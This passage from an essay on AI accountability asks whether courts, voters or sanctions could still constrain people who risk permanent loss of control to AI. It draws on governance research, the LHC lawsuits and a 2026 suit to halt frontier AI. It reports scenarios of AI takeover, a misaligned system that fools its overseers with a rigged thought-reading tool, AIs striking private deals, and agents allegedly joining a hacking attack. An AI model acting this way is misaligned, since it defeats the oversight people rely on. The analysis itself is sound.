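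Accountability depends more on whether people can take a power back from AI than on whether that power counts as governing or as a task. A city can ban driverless cars if they start killing pedestrians. Building the next generation of AI is technically a task too, but people might never regain control of it if they hand it to AI. Amodei himself thinks this work may need limits. His company, Anthropic, has already moved partway towards this, reporting that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September.

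If a whole population voted to hand power to an AI and it ruled kindly, the voters could still criticise the politicians who had proposed the handover, and perhaps jail them. But they could not dismiss the AI. They would have collectively used their freedom to give it up, which Mill thought no individual could do.

### Disasters that leave the courts standing

The number of people a disaster kills is a poor guide to whether anyone can still be held to account afterwards. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349, but manor courts kept meeting, and Parliament passed a law to hold down wages in 1351. A coup carried out with AI might kill nobody and still leave no court able to try its leaders.

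AI executives seem to expect a disaster that they would have to answer for. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report from October that leaders at several companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Executives would plan for a revolt only if they expected the public to be able to revolt. After such a disaster, Congress could hold hearings, prosecutors could bring charges, and victims could sue, although the damages might bankrupt the company.

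Surviving institutions do not always use their power well. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The company paid $470 million in 1989, and in 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven former employees to two years in prison. The American chairman, Warren Anderson, never returned to India to stand trial. This was a poor result for the victims, but governments could have improved it at any time in those 26 years, for example by extraditing Anderson.

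### An AI system or a later civilization as judge

If no human forum survived, perhaps an AI could judge the ten committee members. An AI that had seized power would lack recognised authority. But before the committee voted, parliament could appoint an AI judge by law and instruct it to preserve the evidence and punish the members if they lost control of the system. The members would then have reason to fear punishment even after a catastrophe, provided they survived it.

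But this judge would have to be strong enough to defy the system that had taken over. A judge that strong should have prevented the takeover, and it might be impossible to remove. It might also make a deal with the other system. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a private deal, and in the race ending that deal harms humanity.

A later civilization might find the committee's records and condemn its members, as historians condemn Nero, but the members would be dead and could not be punished. *AI 2027* describes a possible exception, in which the AI scans its victims' brains for possible study or revival. If the members were revived, a later court could in principle try them in person. Even a fair court, though, would judge them by its own standards rather than those of the people they had put at risk.

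While humans were still around, they would also need some way to check an AI judge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A parliament can leave interest rates to a central bank because it can follow the bank's explanations, assess its results and take back its powers. A large enough gap in ability between people and an AI would weaken all three checks. People might not understand the AI's reasons, and they could assess its record only on questions they could answer for themselves. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the misaligned system exploits this weakness by building a tool for reading AI thoughts that is right in every test but wrong about the system's own intentions.

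Rost also finds that checks which normally work separately would start to fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to see what the system is doing. Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper each miss one abuse in ten. If they investigate independently, only one abuse in a thousand escapes all three, but if they rely on the same AI for their analysis, that may rise to one in ten.

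A superintelligent ruler would fail four of Rost's six requirements for legitimate authority. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the ruler's remit and keeping other institutions able to cope if the ruler broke down. Meeting the other two requirements, giving citizens reasons they can understand and protecting them from domination, would need new political theory.

An AI system could more safely act as an investigator for a human court. If it reported that someone had altered a safety test on a certain date, human experts could often confirm this from the files, even if they would never have found it themselves. If it reported that a 5% risk had been worth taking, nobody could confirm that from the files.

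### How likely the permanent outcomes are

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%, the same as the committee's figure. The question combined several rows of the table, so we can't tell whether respondents worried more about extinction or about living under an AI they could not remove. It was also about the human species as a whole, so respondents may not have counted a coup, which would disempower most people but make a few extremely powerful.

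Some researchers think these numbers are far too high. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Even if she is right, a coup would still be possible, because an obedient system would be more useful to its plotters than a rebellious one. The paper uses "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, so most of the outcomes in the table fall outside the debate.

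Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they trace it to 1990s science fiction and deny that AI will lead to a bureaucracy without people. Mills reports that by November, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced many insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Those breakthroughs are strong evidence about what AI can do, but weaker evidence that governments will let it run a tax office unsupervised.

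### One decisive moment or many

The example of the ten assumes that a single vote settles everything. Critics think people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe, an idea Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. If there were ten such chances, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping the disaster, it would get past all of them less than once in a thousand times. This is reassuring only if the checkpoints are independent, because a system that had learned to deceive its monitors could pass all ten in the same way.

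In *AI 2027*, the members who vote to continue allow the use of one system without choosing to give up control forever. They later grant its successor more autonomy a step at a time, and the last chance to stop becomes clear only "in retrospect". If the members vote to slow down instead, they face another gamble six months later, when the safety team has only one chance to get a superintelligence right.

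Kokotajlo's team now wants to spread the decisions over a longer period. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's sequel to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the process reversible. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says development should take perhaps a decade rather than a year. A slower process would give parliaments and courts time to examine each step and let voters replace the people in charge between steps.

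Taking smaller steps does not necessarily reduce the danger. Ten decisions that each carry a 0.5% risk of permanent loss of control carry a combined risk of about 4.9%, almost the same as the committee's. Ten smaller decisions are better than one vote if the early ones reveal mistakes that people can correct before the next. If they reveal nothing, the main difference is that responsibility is spread over ten committees, each of which can truthfully say it accepted only a 0.5% risk.

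## Whether the prospect of later sanctions changes what decision-makers do

Each of those ten committees would also expect less blame than a single committee that took the whole risk, and might be less careful as a result. The views described so far imply different answers to the factual question of whether people become less careful when they expect no later judgement. If power is safe only when others can remove the people who hold it, officials should behave worse once nobody can remove them. On Mansbridge's selection model, well-chosen people should behave much the same either way. Those who count on decision-makers sharing the danger expect fear of the disaster to replace fear of punishment.

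Researchers have studied politicians in their last permitted term, companies too poor to pay for the damage they cause, and volunteers who did or did not have to justify their decisions, but nobody has studied a committee that could stop every court from functioning.

### Governors who could not run again

Many American states limit how long a governor may serve, so a governor in the last permitted term cannot run for re-election. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared these governors with those who could run again, using data from 1950 to 1986. It found that taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. An earlier draft also reported effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation.

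Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run for re-election, but the effect gradually disappeared when Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s. They suspected their analysis had left something out.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose proposed an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). In the 1950s, most governors who could not run again were in their first term, because their states allowed only one. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states began to allow two. After that, most governors in their last permitted term had already been re-elected. They had less reason to make an effort, but they had four years' experience and had survived an election that removed some of the worst performers.

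To separate incentives from competence, Alt and his co-authors compared two groups of governors with a baseline of first-term governors who could not run again. First-term governors who could run again had the same experience as the baseline group but a stronger incentive. Second-term governors who could not run again had the same weak incentive but had already won re-election. The table shows how each group differed from the baseline in the 14 states.

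| | First term, could run again (incentive) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, possibly by chance |

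When states began to allow a second term, governors in their last term were more competent but had a weaker incentive, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This would explain why the effect that Besley and Case had found faded.

The finding that competence mattered as much as incentives gives some support to the case for careful selection. But, as in Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei's model, selection worked because voters could replace governors who disappointed them. Alt and colleagues also could not tell how much of the competence effect came from selection rather than practice in the job.

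The effects of incentives were modest, and not everyone would see higher taxes and spending as a sign of bad government. Slower growth is harder to defend, and the 0.66-point difference was about a quarter of these states' average growth rate. A state might also have changed its law to keep a particularly good governor, which would distort the comparison, but excluding governors who were in office when the law changed made the estimates larger or left them about the same.

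A governor who cannot run again still has to deal with a legislature, courts and newspapers, and may hope to become a senator. These figures therefore measure the effect of removing one source of accountability, re-election, while several others remain.

### Mayors and the auditors

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing towns by lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 people spent about a week examining the accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. The town of Itapetinga, in the state of Bahia, had invited bids for school lunches 16 times, and 12 of those times it received only one bid. Officials had announced each contract an hour before the deadline, and the only company to reply in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

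Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared 270 mayors in their first term with 206 in their second. Fraud, theft and inflated bills accounted for 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, a difference that Ferraz and Finan put at 27%. After they adjusted for other differences between the towns and their mayors, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 per town.

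Second-term mayors might also have stolen more because they had had longer to learn how, or because their towns were more tolerant of corruption. To test this, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won re-election in 2000 with towns where he had narrowly lost, since these should otherwise be similar. The gap was still between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, although the estimates were imprecise. It also remained when they compared second-term mayors only with newcomers who went on to win re-election, or with first-term mayors who had held local office before. They could not completely rule out that mayors become more corrupt with practice.

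The gap was small in towns with a local prosecutor or local media, most likely because a prosecutor or journalist could still expose a mayor whom voters could no longer dismiss. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. After a disaster, the ten would have no prosecutor or journalist to take the place of voters, so the towns without media are a better guide to their case than the average town, although there were only about 80 of them.

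The auditors also recorded faults that voters seldom notice, such as spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. Ferraz and Finan found no clear sign that mayors who could run again committed fewer of these. The prospect of an election improved only conduct that voters were likely to find out about. The same would probably apply to an AI company, because outsiders can see when it releases a product but not which safety tests it skipped.

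Even in towns whose mayors did not face another election, auditors found no corruption in more than nine-tenths of the money they examined. This suggests that most officials do not steal everything they can once voters can no longer vote them out. But elections had not kept corrupt officials out of office either, since auditors found at least one corrupt transaction in 79% of the audited towns.

Mayors who could run again had good reason to worry about being caught. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that the audits reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. Later researchers have questioned whether voters drive the improvement in mayors' conduct or whether mayors mainly fear the central government. Diaz (2023), in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash*,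 supports the voter explanation, arguing that mayors act early to avoid losing support.

### Drillers who could abandon their wells

When an oil well runs dry, its owner is supposed to plug it so it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. In Texas in the late 1990s, a fifth of oil and gas producers earned less than about $27,000 a year from all their wells. These companies were judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay what a court might order. Many went out of business, leaving the state with unplugged "orphan" wells.

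In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to buy a bond, which works like insurance for the state. The requirement applied to each company when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, insurers based the price on a company's finances and safety record. A careless company had to find an insurer willing to accept some of the risk, and could no longer leave all of it to the public.

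In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to see what changed. About 15% of producers left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, up from 9% the year before. The share was 28% among the smallest fifth of producers and 7% among the largest fifth, the same as before for the largest. The number of wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three.

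Boomhower's online appendix also reports that violations of water protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig. To check whether something else had made the whole industry safer, Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. This reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to about half, which is still large. The blowout records cover whole states rather than individual companies, so they cannot show which companies became more careful.

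Large companies, which already had enough money to lose, hardly changed their conduct. Some small companies improved, but others with bad records left, and their wells often went to larger companies with better records. As with the governors, sanctions worked partly by changing people's behavior and partly by changing who was in charge.

Small drillers are probably the closest match for the ten in any of these studies. Like the ten, a driller with no assets escapes sanctions only if something goes badly wrong, whereas a last-term mayor escapes the voters whether he steals or not. The Texas results suggest that this arrangement makes serious accidents more common. They also show that the state could correct it, but only because a bond could cover the cost of plugging a well.

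Companies that have money can still avoid paying by selling their liabilities. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year. Wells that brought in little money were the most likely to be sold, and the buyers were often smaller companies.

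One innocent explanation is that small companies have lower costs and can keep an old well profitable for longer. Armitage and her co-authors found that wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The sales may not explain the whole difference, because owners may have chosen to sell the wells that were hardest to plug. An AI company that feared liability could similarly move its most dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

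### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists can test accountability more directly by telling some volunteers, but not others, that they will have to explain their decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to justify a decision often makes people think harder, but makes them more self-critical only under certain conditions. People do best if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular answer.

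The prospect of having to justify a decision has more effect when people know about it before they weigh the evidence. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, volunteers read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not. Once people have made up their minds, the prospect of questions mostly encourages them to prepare a defence. This is a concern with the executives among the ten, who might already have made up their minds after years of telling investors that their system would be safe.

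People tend to shift their views towards what they know their audience wants to hear. Full accountability to a government in a hurry to beat China might therefore make a committee more reckless. The extra effort that accountability prompts can also be wasted. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that volunteers who had to justify their predictions of students' grades paid more attention to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything they knew.

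In an experiment published in 1994, Tetlock and Boettger asked volunteers to decide whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. People who had to justify their decision were more reluctant to approve a drug that was not already on sale. They were also more inclined to pass the decision to someone else or postpone it, even when they would learn nothing by waiting. Drug regulators face the same temptation, because patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than patients who would have benefited from a rejected one.

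Such defensiveness might not make a committee more cautious when it decides whether to risk everyone's lives. Defensive people choose whatever will bring them the least blame, and for the ten members this might be approval, since people could blame them for a refusal but no one would be left to blame them for a catastrophe.

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students invested in one of two beers and then learned that it was selling badly. Those who expected to be judged on their reasoning were less inclined to put more money into it than those who expected to be judged on the results. Many psychologists concluded from such studies that it was better to judge the process, because people who fear a bad result will try to rescue a bad decision.

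Welton Chang and colleagues tested this advice over a much longer period in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups in a ten-month tournament. One group was accountable for the quality of its reasoning, another for its accuracy, a third for both, and the fourth for neither. All three accountable groups did better than the fourth. The accuracy group did better than the reasoning group, and its lead grew over time, but the reasoning group wrote explanations that were more useful to others.

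The forecasters saw how hundreds of events turned out, so they could learn from their mistakes. The students in the beer experiment had much less chance to do so. The ten would be more like the students, because they could not learn from a disaster in time to do better. Judging them on their reasoning would then be the only practical option, even though it worked less well in the tournament. The clearer explanations would also help parliament before the vote.

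Most of the volunteers in the earlier experiments were students, and the worst they faced was a few minutes of embarrassment. The experiments are better evidence about how people prepare for questions than about how executives behave when they might lose a fortune or go to prison.

### Danger that the decision-maker shares

A governor who overspends is unlikely to die as a result, and the owner of an oil company is usually far from the rig. The ten, however, would be risking their own lives or freedom, so fear might make them careful even if they expected no trial.

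Drunk driving offers a rough test of whether penalties deter people who already risk their own lives as well as other people's. In December 1982 the Australian state of New South Wales began to stop drivers at random and test their breath. Road deaths fell from 1,253 in 1982 to 966 in 1983. A recession may have accounted for part of the fall by keeping people off the roads, but the threat of a fine still seems to have deterred many drivers who had not been put off by the danger of a crash.

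The comparison has limits. The chance of dying on any one drunken journey is far below 5%, and people who ignore a very small risk may still take a larger one seriously. The ten would also be sober and have months to think. But they would have far more to gain.

The leaders of an AI company that has released many systems without a disaster might become overconfident, just as a driver who gets home safely after drinking tends to worry less the next time.

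Most of the evidence concerns people who make the same sort of decision many times. Governors sign budgets every year or two, and drillers operate many wells, so they can learn what gets punished and adjust. People who make a decision only once have to imagine the punishment without having experienced it. They may respond less to a possible sanction, and if so, removing it would also change their decisions less, though no study has established how much less.

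Even a small effect on the ten's conduct could matter more than the large effect on the mayors' did. If the ten skipped some tests because no one would judge them later, and accepted a 6% rather than a 5% risk of a disaster that would kill everyone, the extra percentage point would amount to 80 million expected deaths.

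## Whether courts can stop a dangerous project before the harm

If a court could stop the ten before they voted, it would matter much less whether they feared a later trial. An injunction is a court order that forbids an action, and people who disobey one can be fined or jailed. It constrains people before they act, while there is still a court to hold them to account. But courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and a judge asked to prevent a catastrophe has only forecasts to rely on.

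### What a plaintiff has to show

Courts usually let people act and make them pay for any damage afterward. But they grant injunctions to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not compensate for, such as a death or the demolition of a historic building. Since a trial can take years, a plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until the trial ends. The law professor Eric Johnson notes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the hearing on this request can come as little as ten days after the defendant receives notice.

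The test in American federal courts comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar off southern California because it can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show four things:

1. They are likely to win at trial.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favours them.
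4. The order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this standard too lenient and lifted the restrictions that the navy had challenged. It added that the navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales.

The requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" is an obstacle to stopping a dangerous AI project in advance. A permanent loss of control would be irreparable, but a 5% chance of it is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. Read literally, the test would let a judge stop the certain demolition of a theatre but not a project that exposes humanity to that risk.

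Judges do not always read the requirement of likely harm literally. In 2011, five states asked a federal appeals court to close shipping locks near Chicago to keep invasive carp out of Lake Michigan. The court thought a more than trivial chance of an invasion counted as likely harm, but it refused the order for other reasons, including the work federal agencies were already doing. Plaintiffs could also argue that exposure to the danger is itself the harm, and that this exposure is certain.

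Johnson found stronger support in a case from 1946. A coal company in eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. Equal numbers of experts testified that this was dangerous and that it was not. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing at the time. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

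No court could apply that sentence consistently, since running the trains was also a gamble with human life. Courts rarely issue orders against mere carelessness. Johnson explains that people seldom need them, because someone whose neighbour gets drunk and fires guns in the front yard, for example, can call the police. A judge has to decide how much danger is too much only when no safety rule covers the case.

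### The Large Hadron Collider

No such rule existed for the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border where the physics laboratory CERN smashes particles together. Some people feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the official reassurances kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might be, if space had extra dimensions. CERN replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that in some scenarios the black holes would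 grow too slowly to matter, and that in the others, observations of very dense stars called white dwarfs ruled out the danger.

Opponents sued in several places. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from lawsuits there, and CERN has a similar treaty with France. The treaties require CERN to offer another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but largely let it choose the form. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.

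In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy over the Large Hadron Collider without a lawyer. Their case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, relied on a law that requires an environmental study before major federal projects. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that the debate mattered to more people than physicists, but she dismissed the case in September 2008 because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it. She suggested that the disagreement belonged in the political process. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, adding that Wagner's speculative fear of harm did not give him standing, the right to bring a case. If the plaintiffs had won, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote the study.

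A German woman tried to make her government use its membership of CERN to stop the Large Hadron Collider from running at full power. The German Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It accepted that the state must protect life against dangerous research, but held that she had not given a coherent account of how the collider could destroy the Earth. The court said she needed to give one however large the alleged disaster, and that general distrust of physics was not enough, because otherwise people could stop any research they disliked by describing a catastrophe.

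No court is reported to have ruled on whether CERN's collider was safe. The Swiss court could not try CERN, the American courts found that the government the plaintiffs had sued did not control the collider, and the German court examined the complaint without assessing the physics. Johnson suspected that most judges would avoid deciding such a case if they had a respectable procedural reason. He thought an Illinois court could have heard one, because a laboratory there was processing the collider's data, but nobody seems to have sued there.

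High-energy collisions began at the Large Hadron Collider in March 2010, and the Earth has survived. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, partly because no one would be alive to observe the opposite result. Johnson also pointed out that a stable black hole might grow slowly at first, so any harm might not be visible yet. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence, since high-energy cosmic rays have been hitting them for a very long time.

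### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

If a judge had reached the merits, the obvious method would have been to multiply the probability of disaster by the loss. American courts sometimes decide negligence cases this way, using Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the probability of an accident times the loss.

Johnson shows that if the loss is infinite, the whole case depends on whether the risk is zero or merely tiny, a difference no physicist could measure. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". If that means zero, the expected loss is zero, but if it means one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and a court should stop the collider regardless of what discoveries it might make possible.

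Putting a price on humanity avoids treating its loss as infinite, but does not help much. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried this for an earlier collider on Long Island, which some people feared would crush the planet into a small ball of "strange matter". Johnson repeated the calculation with two slightly different guesses.

| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
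| Cost of building and running it | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Loss if everyone dies | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance of disaster over ten years | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | −$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

Posner had valued each life at only $50,000, because people demand little money to accept very small risks, and Johnson used $35,000. At the more usual $5 million, the expected loss would be $30 billion. Counting everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth would make it more than a hundred million times larger. But American courts traditionally award nothing for death itself, only for the suffering beforehand and the losses of survivors, so they would assign no damages to a quick end of the world that left no survivors.

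The probability is no more reliable. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whom Johnson cites, point out that an expert's figure is correct only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an expert calculates that a project has a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database are later retracted. If the chance that the expert's argument is flawed is the same, and a flawed argument leaves even a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the possibility of a flawed argument adds about 60 in a billion to the risk. Nearly all the risk then comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong, which the expert's calculation leaves out.

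The committee's 5% is too large to treat as zero. But a judge would still have to guess how bad the end of human control would be and weigh that against benefits such as longer lives. Small changes in those guesses could again reverse the result.

### Judging the people who vouch for safety

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and institutions that say a project is safe. A judge who cannot check the physics can still find out who paid for a safety report, whether its authors were in a hurry and what happened to colleagues who disagreed. Courts routinely assess witnesses this way and can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Johnson groups the questions under four possible sources of error.

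| Possible source of error | Questions for the judge | What Johnson found at CERN |
|---|---|---|
| The theory | How new is it? Are experts still arguing about it? Have earlier assurances failed? | Three main safety arguments in nine years, the first two abandoned |
| The work | How complicated is the argument? How many assumptions has nobody tested? Could there be errors in the data, sums or software? | Part of the case rested on eight stars, five of them from a single paper |
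| The group | Can people raise doubts without damaging their careers? Do leaders already want a particular answer? Does anyone listen to outsiders? | A leading physicist dismissed critics as "nuts" |
| The incentives | Who employs the assessors? What would they lose if the project stopped? Would they accept more risk than the public? | Every author of the two main papers on black holes had ties to CERN |

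Under one set of assumptions, physicists who assessed the Long Island collider could say only that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below one in 5,000, which they called a comfortable margin. With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 5,000 amounted to 1.2 million expected deaths. The physicists revised their paper after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticised their reasoning.

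A court could ask the same questions of an AI company. A judge does not need to understand how a model works to ask whether the company's testers can delay a release, or how often the company's predictions about its models have been wrong.

This approach tests whether an assurance is trustworthy, but an untrustworthy assurance can still be true. CERN did badly on Johnson's preliminary assessment, yet he remained undecided about whether a judge should stop the collider. Most large organisations employ their own safety staff and dislike delays, so a court that stopped every project with these faults would stop many harmless ones.

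The German court's requirement could correct this. Plaintiffs would first have to describe a plausible route to disaster and address the relevant science. If they succeeded, the judge would use Johnson's questions to decide how much to trust the defendants' reply. An order to stop the project could be temporary. Johnson mentions a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero for one team to assess an experiment as objectively as possible while another tries to prove it dangerous. A judge could halt a project until both teams had reported.

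### A German ruling that protected future freedom

Eleven years after the collider case, the German Constitutional Court did act against a future harm.

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the country's 2019 climate law, which required emissions in 2030 to be 55% below 1990 levels but didn't specify enough about cuts after that. Government advisers estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, and the law would have allowed the country to emit most of that by 2030. People would then have had to cut emissions so fast that almost everything they did, from heating a home to travelling, might have been severely limited.

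The court held that the law already affected these people's freedom, because nobody could take back the emissions it permitted. It told parliament to set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would be cut after 2030. Parliament acted within months, raising the 2030 target for emissions cuts to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

This reasoning suits lock-in well because it protects people's future choices as well as their lives. It resembles Thompson's argument that each generation must leave its successors control over their own decisions. By the same logic, a law that let the ten risk a permanent loss of control would already burden everyone's future freedom.

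But the climate case was much easier than the collider case. The judges could rely on widely accepted science and a rough carbon budget, and they were reviewing their own parliament's law. They left the 2030 target in place and let parliament decide how to divide up the later cuts. AI has no agreed limit on risk comparable to the carbon budget, and a German ruling would not bind an American company. American courts have been more reluctant. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by 21 young people, *Juliana v. United States*, because it thought only the elected branches could provide the remedy they wanted.

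### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four American nonprofits have asked a court to stop the development of advanced AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

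They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

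- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite past incidents as well as future danger.

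Much of the complaint consists of warnings from the companies themselves. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a securities filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

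These quotations help with the problem that troubled Johnson, the shortage of experts without a stake in the project. CERN's physicists said their machine was safe, which was in their interest, while the AI executives warned of disaster despite a similar interest. A court can normally admit a defendant's own statements as evidence against it.

Still, the warnings are a poor substitute for a forecast. "Really, really badly" could mean many things short of extinction, and some of the remarks are more than ten years old. If O'Sullivan is right that talk of extinction helps companies raise money, executives also had a reason to exaggerate. And if judges stop companies based on their leaders' frank remarks, other leaders will keep quiet and the public will know less about the danger.

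The incidents are a stronger basis for a court order because a judge can investigate them without settling any argument about superintelligence. The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. But a court usually has to match its order to the wrong that was proved, so proof of hacking might lead only to stricter isolation of AI agents during tests.

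By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case had probably barely begun in early December.

The plaintiffs have some advantages over Wagner and Sancho. *Winter* does not bind California's courts, which mainly consider the chance of success and the harm to each side in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, which helps when the danger is grave but uncertain. The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss as sufficient for an organisation in a 2023 case.

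Florida has made a narrower request. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and on 28 September it asked a court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026) to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company may have had other reasons, but a lawsuit can evidently put pressure on a developer before a judge rules. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

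### Whether a judge should decide

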